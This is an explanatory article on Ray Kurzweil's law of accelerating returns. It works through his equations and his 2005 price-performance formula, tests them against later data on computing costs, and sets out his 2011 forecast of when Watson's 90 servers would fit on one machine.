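# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the claim that AI efficiency doubles on a fixed schedule

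## What the law of accelerating returns says

The law of accelerating returns is a theory of technical progress by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. He introduced it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and restated it in 2001, 2005 and 2024. According to Kurzweil, information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He and others have used the law to predict when particular machines will be possible. A simple example is predicting when one server could run Watson, the IBM question-answering system that filled 90 servers when it beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011.

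The answer depends on how much better a server has to become (about 90 times) and how long servers take to become twice as good. The law is about this doubling time, and Kurzweil gives two different accounts of it. In some places he writes of a doubling every year, as if the period were fixed, while in others the period itself keeps shrinking. "Twice as good" is also ambiguous, since a computer can improve per dollar, per unit of electricity or in several other ways, and these measures do not all improve at the same rate.

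### Kurzweil's statement

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil developed his own version from data on computers. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls gathering figures on information technologies during the 1990s and refining mathematical models of them.

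*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) is the most compact full statement of the law. Kurzweil argues that evolution, broadly defined to include both living things and machines, produces more capable methods at each stage. These methods are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Chip design is the clearest technical example. Kurzweil (2004) points out in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas their successors use workstations that fill in many details of the next design.

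Kurzweil adds a second, economic feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it further. He concludes that the rate of exponential growth must itself grow exponentially. In the last part of the law, he holds that any one technical approach, which he calls a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, and growth continues as another approach replaces it.

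In the general version of the law, what grows is "order", by which Kurzweil means information that fits a purpose: survival for an organism, something like economic success for a technology. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he grants that order is hard to measure and that each case needs its own measure of success, which makes the general law hard to check. His best-known figure is also hard to check, because nobody has a way to count years of progress. In his 2001 essay, he predicts about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2001 rate, on the ground that this rate doubles every decade. He gets that figure if each whole decade is credited with the rate reached at its end. Smooth compounding gives about 15,000, but the difference hardly matters when the unit can't be measured. The law becomes testable when it is applied to calculations per second per dollar, which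 anyone can work out from a price list and a specification.

### Moore's law and the succession of paradigms

Moore's law is a much narrower claim. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore of Intel noted that manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on an integrated circuit every 24 months. Kurzweil adds that electrons in a smaller circuit have less distance to travel, so the circuit also runs about twice as fast. Twice as many transistors running twice as fast give four times the computing power in two years, so computing power doubles every year while the number of transistors doubles every two.

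Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by the speed that $1,000 bought, and found rapid growth long before the integrated circuit existed. The series runs from electromechanical calculators of the kind used in the 1890 United States census through relay machines, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. His law covers all five of these paradigms, including the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes. He expected Moore's law to end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

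In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then explosively, then levelling off. He argues that the overall trend does not level off because research money moves to possible successors as a paradigm matures, and one of them is generally already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. The long exponential is therefore a series of S-curves. Fisher and Severini identify this distinction between a single technology and the overall pattern as Kurzweil's departure from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had earlier argued that a technological "singularity" was coming.

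Kurzweil uses the cascade to answer the standard objection that exponential growth stops when resources are exhausted, as it does when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food and space. He argues that technology draws on the tools of the previous stage and on human ingenuity under changing market conditions, both of which he regards as "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy will eventually limit growth, but not within this century.

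This argument relies on four past successions and is weaker than it looks. Demand for faster computers can fund the search for a new method, but it cannot ensure that one is physically possible, or that it will arrive in time and with enough room for improvement to keep the curve smooth.

### Simple and double exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its present size. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The speed of this growth can be described by its rate, 1% a year, or by its doubling time, which stays constant at about 70 years. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

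Simple exponential growth already speeds up in one sense, as when a savings account with a fixed interest rate earns more dollars each year than the year before. The phrase "the rate of progress increases exponentially" fits this kind of growth, which often causes confusion. Double exponential growth is a stronger claim, because the percentage growth rate itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks and the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale.

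In the full, stronger form of Kurzweil's law, the doubling time itself shrinks. In 2001 he reported that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Measured from 1930, the middle of the first period, the doubling time fell to one third in about 70 years, or by roughly 1.6% a year. A fixed schedule of "doubling every year" holds the doubling time at its value around 2001.

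In his later book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the price-performance of computing from 1939 to 2023 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means simple exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months. If it had kept shrinking by 1.6% a year from twelve months in 2001, it would have reached about eight months by 2024. The comparison is rough because the two graphs use different selections of machines, but the full law requires the doubling time to fall, and sixteen months is longer than the 2001 figure.

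### The derivation

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the mathematics, which uses three variables. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The constants are c₁, c₂ and so on.

The model starts from two equations:

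V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In words, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power. Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge now grows in proportion to itself, exactly like the bank account, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. V grows at the same rate, since it is proportional to W. The doubling time is ln 2/(c₁c₂), a constant. So the first feedback loop alone produces a simple exponential and nothing more.

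To get the second level Kurzweil brings in N, the resources that people devote to computation, and lets them grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that goes on, which is the power of each unit multiplied by the number of units. Substitution gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

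with W₀ here a constant and no longer the starting value. This is an exponential inside an exponential. The growth rate at any moment is c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which rises without end, so the doubling time falls without end.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil starts from the same equations but solves them incorrectly. His solution is a constant raised to a multiple of t, with the result raised to a multiple of t again. The two exponents multiply to give t², so the growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially. The appendix corrects this error.

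Kurzweil's 2005 algebra is sound, but its conclusions depend on the starting equations, which are all assumptions. He takes the exponential growth of resources from observation and assumes that new knowledge is proportional to computing power, without deriving either. The model includes no engineers, factories or physical limits. It also leaves out paradigms, which are a separate argument for ignoring those limits. Only evidence can show whether progress feeds on itself in this way.

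Kurzweil defends V = c₁W as conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design that each double computing power would together quadruple it. If this multiplication makes power grow exponentially with knowledge, the equation becomes dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. The same happens for any growth of the form dW/dt = W^a when a is greater than 1. Kurzweil works through both cases in the appendix but sets them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to reconcile with finite matter and energy, and because the data look to him like a double exponential.

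The model's behaviour therefore depends sharply on the value of a. Growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. When a is slightly higher, growth is explosive; *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in models of this family. When a is below 1, growth is slower than any exponential and the doubling time keeps lengthening. Kurzweil does not work through this last case, which is the one a sceptic would pick. He also derives the double exponential a second way, by adding a term for network effects, dW/dt = W + W ln W, because the value of a network of n users is, he reasons, proportional to n log n. This version doesn't need resources to grow, but it assumes that knowledge behaves like a network.

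The model also fits some of Kurzweil's own numbers badly. The constant c₄ is both the growth rate of resources and the rate at which the doubling time shrinks. The doubling times he reports imply a c₄ of about 1.6% a year, at which resources would only have tripled between 1930 and 2001. He puts the resources available for computation in 2005 at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.6% growth, they would have been some $300 billion a year in 1930, before electronic computers existed. Real spending must have grown far faster. If so, extra money sped up progress much less than proportionally, and the equation dW/dt = c₂NV overstates its effect.

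### The arithmetic of doubling

Forecasts made with the law seldom use any of these equations. They use a fixed doubling time T and an improvement factor R, the number of times better that something has to become. The number of doublings needed is

n = log₂ R

that is, the power to which one must raise 2 to get R. The waiting time is n × T.

For Watson, R is 90, which takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5, doublings. With a doubling every year, one server of the same price would match the original 90 after 6.5 years, in the summer of 2017. With a doubling every eighteen months, the date is late 2020, and with one every two years, it is early 2024. All three dates assume that the software stays the same and that the work divides neatly among machines.

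The wait also depends on the target device. In the week of the broadcast, SiliconANGLE (2011), a technology news site, calculated when an ordinary laptop would match Watson. It estimated that each of Watson's servers was equivalent to 48 laptops, and the whole system to 4,320. A laptop would therefore need about 12 doublings to match Watson, which at eighteen months each would take 18 years, until 2029.

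The same formula also gives the doubling time from the total growth. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he finished the 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months, as he says.

An error in the doubling time T changes the wait much more than a proportional error in the factor R. If Watson had really needed 180 servers, R would be twice as large, but n would rise only from 6.5 to 7.5. Doubling T would double the whole wait. Kurzweil relies on the small effect of R when he argues that being wrong by orders of magnitude about the brain's capacity shifts his dates by only a few years. He notes that a factor of 100 shifts them by about six years. He is right if the doubling time holds, so the doubling time is the main number to dispute.

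If the full law is true, treating T as fixed makes little difference over a few years. If the doubling time starts at one year and shrinks by 1.6% a year, the 6.5 doublings for Watson take about 6.2 years, which moves the forecast by four months. Over fifty years, however, the fixed schedule gives 50 doublings and the shrinking one about 76, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of tens of millions. A fixed doubling time is therefore a reasonable approximation for estimating when Watson fits on one server, but not for Kurzweil's dates in the 2040s.

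### What is doubling

The word "efficiency" covers at least five quantities in this debate, and a doubling time for one says little about the others.

| Quantity | What one counts | How it can improve while others stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Calculations per second that a constant dollar buys | A manufacturer halves the price of an unchanged chip |
| Energy efficiency | Calculations per joule of electricity | A redesigned chip does the same work at the same price on half the power |
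| Algorithmic efficiency | Computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Programmers find a better method and run it on the old machines |
| Model size for a fixed performance | Parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model | Developers train a smaller model for longer until it matches a larger one |
| Price of a fixed result | Dollars for an answer of a given quality | A seller accepts a thinner margin |

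The first two concern hardware, and only the first is V in Kurzweil's equations. The third and fourth concern software. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his argument by the research group AI Impacts, quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, so he does not claim that better hardware alone will provide the software. The price of a result reflects all of these factors, as well as what competitors charge.

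Better chips could reduce Watson's 90 servers to one, and so could better programs on the same chips. A hardware trend can predict only when better chips would do so. Also, a server that does 90 times as much work per dollar may still use as much electricity as before, which doesn't help someone trying to match the brain's power consumption.

When two of the quantities are multiplied together, their doubling or halving rates add. The cost of the computing behind an answer is the number of calculations times the price of each. If the number halved every year and the price every two years, the cost would halve one and a half times a year, or once every eight months. A chart of chips alone would not show this rate. In the usual design, a model with half the parameters does about half the calculations for each word it produces, so a forecaster who counts both the drop in size and the drop in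 calculations counts the same saving twice.

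## Computing power per dollar, 1900 to 2025

Price-performance has the longest record of the five quantities and is the only one for which Kurzweil published a formula with numbers, so anyone can compare his law with later machines.

### The 2005 formula

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fits a single curve to his 49 machines, priced in constant dollars:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

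S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The curve has the double exponential shape that Kurzweil derives in the same appendix. The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, so the term that begins with 6.00 grows by a factor of 3.4 every century, from 6 in 1900 to 20.4 in 2000. Subtracting 11 gives the exponent of ten, which is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000. On this curve, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000.

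For 2023, raising the ratio 3.4 to the power 1.23 gives 4.505. Six times that is 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves an exponent of 16.03, so S is about 1.1 × 10¹⁶. The growing term, which is 27.03 in 2023, rises by about 1.22% a year, and S doubles whenever the exponent rises by 0.301. The doubling time in years is therefore 24.6 divided by the growing term.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
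|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2011 | 2.2 trillion | 1.05 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.66 |

The curve's doubling time averages 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950 and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966, close to the three and two years that Kurzweil states for those periods. For 2001 it is 1.2 years, slightly longer than the one year he states.

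Kurzweil takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to simulate the functions of a human brain. From this trend, he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. By about 2049, he expects $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion brains.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because the curve has three adjustable constants and spans more than fourteen powers of ten. On a chart with that range, a machine ten times better or worse than the curve still appears close to it.

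### Nordhaus's series

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus assembled prices and speeds for 253 devices, about five times as many as Kurzweil. He was interested in how far official statistics understate the fall in computer prices. His unit of speed is that of a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

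No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus links several together. For the earliest devices he uses the time they take to add. For recent ones he uses standard suites of programs, and in between he uses formulas that combine speed with memory. One of these, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

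The top line is an estimate of how much information one operation delivers, and the bottom line is the average time per operation when there are seven additions to each multiplication. Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked the two ends against each other. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand, while the chained index gave 410 billion, a negligible difference over so wide a range.

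The growth rates are harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's law. Nordhaus finds a sharp break in the trend, most likely in 1944, though he cannot rule out neighbouring years from his data. Before the break, the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The table below converts his rates into doubling times and compares them with the averages from Kurzweil's formula. The rates are logarithmic, so 69.3% a year means doubling every year.

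| Period | Annual fall in cost (Nordhaus) | Doubling time in years (Nordhaus) | Doubling time in years (Kurzweil's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than 100 | 3.1 (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

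Nordhaus's series has about 41 doublings from 1945 to 2006, close to the 38 in Kurzweil's formula, but their timing differs. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time falls smoothly. In Nordhaus's series, it becomes twice as long between the 1940s and the early 1980s, then drops below one year, then rises slightly. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown and leaves it as an open question.

Kurzweil is right that computing improved faster at the end of the twentieth century than in the middle. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and 64% a year afterwards, equivalent to doubling times of 1.9 and 1.1 years for computing power per dollar. But his data fit two jumps, one in the 1940s and one in the 1980s, better than steady acceleration. A constant doubling time of about a year and a half would also give the right total improvement for the postwar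 period.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the period before the Second World War. Kurzweil's doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 makes 13 doublings, while Nordhaus's rates give fewer than four. The records for this period are poor. Nordhaus considers prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940, and some estimates for early machines differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of nine doublings, a factor of about 500, so the choice of machines and the way of costing them must also matter. Nordhaus prices a year's use of a machine, including interest, depreciation and running costs, whereas Kurzweil counts the computing power that $1,000 buys.

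The two series are not entirely independent, because the first version of Nordhaus's study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), used data from both Moravec and Kurzweil. Nordhaus asked them how they had arrived at the speeds of pre-1945 machines, but the inquiries "produced no useful responses", and he could trace at least partial data for only 10 of the 18 earliest systems. By 2007 he had replaced much of this material with army manuals, historical sources and later compilations, and the break in the 1940s remained.

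AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out another flaw in the 2001 work, a chart whose vertical axis seems to be wrong by about seven powers of ten. Prices read off that chart would be wrong by the same factor, but the growth rates are unaffected because a mislabelled axis shifts the whole curve without changing its slope.

### Slower growth after 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched the scores of ordinary processors (CPUs) on a standard set of programs with chip prices. They also added a separate series for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and which AI developers now use heavily.

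Their percentages understate the annual falls in cost because they come from base-10 logarithms. The "8%" annual fall in the cost of GPU computing after 2015 is really about 17%. Their average doubling time for CPU computing per dollar is 1.5 years between 2000 and 2005, 3.4 years between 2005 and 2015, and 21 years between 2015 and 2022. For GPUs it is 2.1 years up to 2015 and 3.7 years after that.

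The figure of 21 years exaggerates the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton average four tests, and on one of them, which times a single task with decimal numbers, computing became more expensive after 2015. They suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users, along with the pandemic's chip shortages, may have pushed up prices. The two tests that measure how much work a chip completes in a given time are better suited to modern processors, which split work among many cores. On those tests, the doubling time after 2015 is six or seven years, still far longer than at any time in Nordhaus's postwar series.

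Other measurements from the period also show a slower pace than Kurzweil's formula. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the price of single-precision calculations, which use 32-bit numbers, fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, so computing power per dollar doubled every three to five years. One of its fits, which runs to early 2017, gives a doubling time of 3.7 years. These figures predate the chips that now dominate AI.

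*Trends in machine learning hardware*, a paper by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Kurzweil's formula has a doubling time of about one year throughout this period, so even the faster of the two estimated rates is only about half of his.

### Testing the formula on recent chips

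The simplest test of the formula is Kurzweil's own later chart, which ends with a 2023 Google computer at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for that year, about 80 times as much. Kurzweil has also cited an Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, about a twentieth of the formula's 2023 value.

Inflation explains some of the gap. US prices rose by roughly three quarters between 2000 and 2023, so if the formula uses dollars from around the year 2000, the Google computer falls short by a factor of a little under 50. The rest of the gap is a real shortfall, most of which arose after Kurzweil published the formula. The formula implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, but his own figure for the increase is 11,200 times.

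The formula reaches the Google computer's level at the start of 2017, about six years before the computer arrived. That error matters little to someone who only wanted to know whether computing would become vastly cheaper, but anyone who planned to buy the capacity of a brain for $1,000 in 2023 would have had to pay about $77,000.

Epoch AI provides a second test, based on what buyers spent. For each quarter, it divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by the amount spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, using data on 24 kinds of chip sold between 2023 and 2025. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

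Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10¹¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. For $1,000 that is 1.75 × 10¹⁴, and the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, about 290 times as much. The formula's figure is also about 110 times what $1,000 bought with Google's TPU v6e, the most cost-effective chip in the data. At the prices Epoch uses, matching Kurzweil's figure for the brain's capacity cost about $57,000 with the average chip and $22,000 with the TPU v6e.

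Improvement over these three years was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, a rate that would double it in 12 years, and then roughly doubled within a year. During the slow period, buyers spent most of their money on one generation of Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200. Epoch estimates that the price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024, which produced only a small gain in performance per dollar. Nvidia then introduced its Blackwell generation, whose share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to nearly four fifths by the end of 2025.

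A three-year average with one such jump in it is a weak basis for a forecast. The first and last quarters alone imply a doubling every 2.1 years, while Epoch's fitted line gives 1.7. Epoch's longer comparison, which covers nine years, also gives 1.7. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times the launch price of Nvidia's 2016 P100 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. The average for 2023 to 2025 therefore does not seem to be a fluke.

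### What counts as a calculation, and as a price

A chip's speed depends on the type of calculation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card with a list price of $1,600, does about 83 trillion general-purpose operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its specialised units for multiplying grids of numbers do 330 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 661 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If half of the numbers are zeros in a suitable pattern, the card can skip them, and Nvidia's figure rises to 1,321 trillion. Someone charting computing power per dollar could therefore plot the card anywhere from 5 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, a 16-fold range. Even the highest value is one-thirteenth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023.

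Shorter numbers are less precise. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is enough for much of the work in AI but too few for many scientific calculations. When a long-run chart begins with 32-bit calculations and ends with 8-bit ones, some of the growth comes from the change of format. Epoch's bit-operations largely remove this effect, because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Dividing Epoch's figure by eight to compare it with Kurzweil's formula favors the formula, because dividing by 32 would make the gap four times as wide.

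The type of machine matters even more. AI Impacts collected prices from around 2015 for a billion floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second, which ranged from 3 cents for the cheapest GPUs to $2.94 for supercomputers and $158 for rented cloud machines. Popular versions of Kurzweil's chart include only the best machines of each period and leave out thousands of ordinary ones, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. That is a reasonable way to show what is possible, but readers learn little from it about the computer a typical buyer gets. Epoch's spending-weighted average is less than half the figure for the best chip.

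Prices are just as hard to establish. Google and Amazon did not sell their AI chips during the years that Epoch covers, so Epoch uses what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia it uses sale prices, which include a large profit margin. Epoch acknowledges that this makes Google's chip look better beside Nvidia's than it would to an outside buyer. Kurzweil's 2023 figure also depends on an uncertain price. It is consistent with Google's TPU v5e, which does 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at a price of about $3,000, but outside estimates of the price run up to $6,000, which would halve the computing power per dollar.

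A chip also accounts for only part of a computer's price. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell PC that contained it cost $809. Switching from the price of whole computers to the price of chips would make computing look almost four times cheaper, even if no price had changed. Epoch's prices cover the chip and its card or module, but not the rest of the server.

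A chip's higher rated speed also doesn't guarantee a faster program. Epoch found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years. A program that spends its time waiting for data gains little from faster arithmetic. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test, even for ordinary office programs. Nordhaus compared two sets of them on the same 30 PCs over 11 months, and performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one set and 24% on the other.

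These choices can move a machine up or down the chart by a factor of ten or more. They affect the doubling time much less if the forecaster makes the same choices at both ends of the period. Over 20 years, a tenfold inconsistency adds or removes 3.3 doublings. If the true doubling time were two years, adding 3.3 doublings would raise the total from ten to 13.3 and shorten the measured doubling time to a year and a half.

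### Whether short periods mislead

In 2023, defenders of the double exponential argued for disregarding the slower measured doubling times of two or three years, because they come from short periods that contain only one paradigm, the GPU. They expected the next paradigm to return computing to the steeper curve. In their view, anyone who had extrapolated a simple exponential over a decade, at any time in the past century, would have forecast too little progress. With a doubling every two years, computing becomes about 11 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030. Under Kurzweil's formula, it becomes about 260 times cheaper, and some of the formula's defenders expected a factor closer to 1,000.

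Nordhaus's series partly supports the claim that simple exponential forecasts are too cautious. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have expected computing power per dollar to double every 3.2 years, but over the next ten years it doubled every 0.9 years. However, a forecaster in 1955 who did the same would have overestimated the computing power of a dollar in 1985 by a factor of about 30.

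The defenders also claimed that the newest hardware was still on the curve, citing a $270 AMD graphics card that does 21.5 trillion operations per second. That is 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, about 1/135 of what Kurzweil's formula predicts. A gap that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than twenty powers of ten, but it equals about seven years of progress at the formula's rate.

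Critics asked how well the curve would forecast later data if it were fitted only to older data, a test the defenders had not run. They also doubted there was any theoretical reason to expect a double exponential and pointed to the physical limits on shrinking transistors. The defenders replied that price-performance does not depend on physics alone, because manufacturers can cut prices as production grows, even if the chips stay the same.

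Chipmakers can cut prices, but only so far. In the financial year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia took in about $61 billion and spent $17 billion on producing what it sold. If it had sold everything at production cost, leaving nothing for research, its customers would have got 3.6 times as much for their money. AMD's revenue was $23 billion and its production costs were $12 billion, so selling at cost would have given its customers less than twice as much. A company can give up its profit margin only once, though cheaper manufacturing could allow further price cuts.

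The argument about short periods fails mainly because the slower trend now spans 18 years. Kurzweil's comparison runs from 2005 to 2023 and ends with a chip designed specifically for AI. In that time, the lead in computing power per dollar passed from CPUs to GPUs and then partly to specialised AI chips, which is the kind of succession that he says keeps the curve going. Growth remained exponential, but the doubling time averaged sixteen months, while the formula required an average of about a year.

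Past data do not rule out a new paradigm that brings another burst of progress like the one after 1985. But if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, starting from the Google computer of 2023, then in about 2031 $1,000 would buy the capacity Kurzweil attributes to one brain, eight years later than he predicted. It would buy the capacity of ten billion brains in the mid-2070s instead of 2049.

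## Kurzweil's forecast for Watson in 2011

In February 2011 Kurzweil predicted that the work of Watson's 90 servers would fit on one server in about seven years and on a personal computer in about ten. This forecast is easier to check than a curve through a century of machines, because it concerns one machine and gives dates.

### How Watson answered a clue

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement, and the contestant has to name the person or thing it describes. The first contestant to press the buzzer may answer but loses money if wrong, so a good player also has to know when not to buzz. When IBM took up the challenge, it already had a question-answering program that four people had worked on for six years. That program got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right.

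Watson, the program that replaced it, worked in stages, which *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes. Watson first analysed the clue to identify the kind of answer required, such as a country, a film or a chess manoeuvre. The team counted 2,500 kinds in a sample of 20,000 clues, too many to prepare for one by one. Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

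For the rest, Watson searched a large store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and pulled out several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and later stages could not recover it if the search had missed it.

A quick filter then cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson searched its texts again for passages supporting each one, and more than 50 scoring programs rated those passages. One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and Watson found a sentence reporting that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. One program counted matching words and scored Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another compared the grammar of the clue with that of the sentence and scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. They ruled out Thoreau as a tax collector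 in 1594, for example, because he was born in 1817.

In the last stage, Watson merged duplicate answers such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then combined the scores using weights it had learned from old questions with known answers. This produced a ranked list and an estimate of how likely the top answer was to be correct. Watson used that estimate, along with the state of the game, to decide whether to buzz.

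Ferrucci and colleagues measured Watson by its precision, the share of its attempted answers that were right. By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted the 70% of clues it was most confident about. Winning human players were typically right on 85% to 95% of their answers, but they answered only 40% to 50% of the clues, partly because their opponents beat them to the buzzer.

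### The machine and the match

Early versions of Watson ran on a single processor and took two hours to answer one question. Because different processors could score different candidate answers at the same time, IBM spread the work over many machines. According to IBM's *Watson* (2011), a white paper published in the month of the broadcast, the finished system had 90 Power 750 servers with a total of 2,880 processor cores. It could perform 80 trillion operations per second and answered in one to six seconds. Two hours divided by 2,880 is 2.5 seconds, so dividing up the work can account for nearly all of the gain in speed.

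The white paper gives Watson's memory as 16 terabytes, while a slide from IBM Research (2010) gives 15. Only about one terabyte of this held text, according to *A Hardware & Software Overview* (Dow, 2011). IBM kept the text in memory because spinning disks were too slow, and Watson had no internet connection during play. Dow estimates that a similar server cost $34,500, so all 90 would have cost about $3.1 million.

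Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that the match ended on 14 January 2011 at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York. It aired on three nights, starting on 14 February. Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

Watson's most famous mistake came in the final round of the first game, when every contestant has to answer. The clue, in the category "US Cities", described Chicago, and Watson answered "Toronto" followed by five question marks. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the question marks indicated low confidence. On an ordinary clue, low confidence would have kept Watson from buzzing.

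### The letter and the chess precedent

Kurzweil's letter is dated 13 February 2011, the day before the first broadcast. He begins with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2002 a program called Deep Fritz played at a similar level on eight personal computers. He then says that the price-performance of computing in general doubles in less than a year. From this he concludes that in about seven years one server will do the work of Watson's 90, and in about ten years a personal computer will. He also expects search engines to process language as Watson does within five years, and he notes that people could use Watson over the internet well before they could own one.

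*The Economist* brought the forecast to a wider audience. In its version, which The Robot Report quotes, the price of a given amount of computing used to halve every 18 months and now halves every 12. The forecast therefore depends on the full law of accelerating returns, in which the doubling time shrinks, and not on a fixed doubling time.

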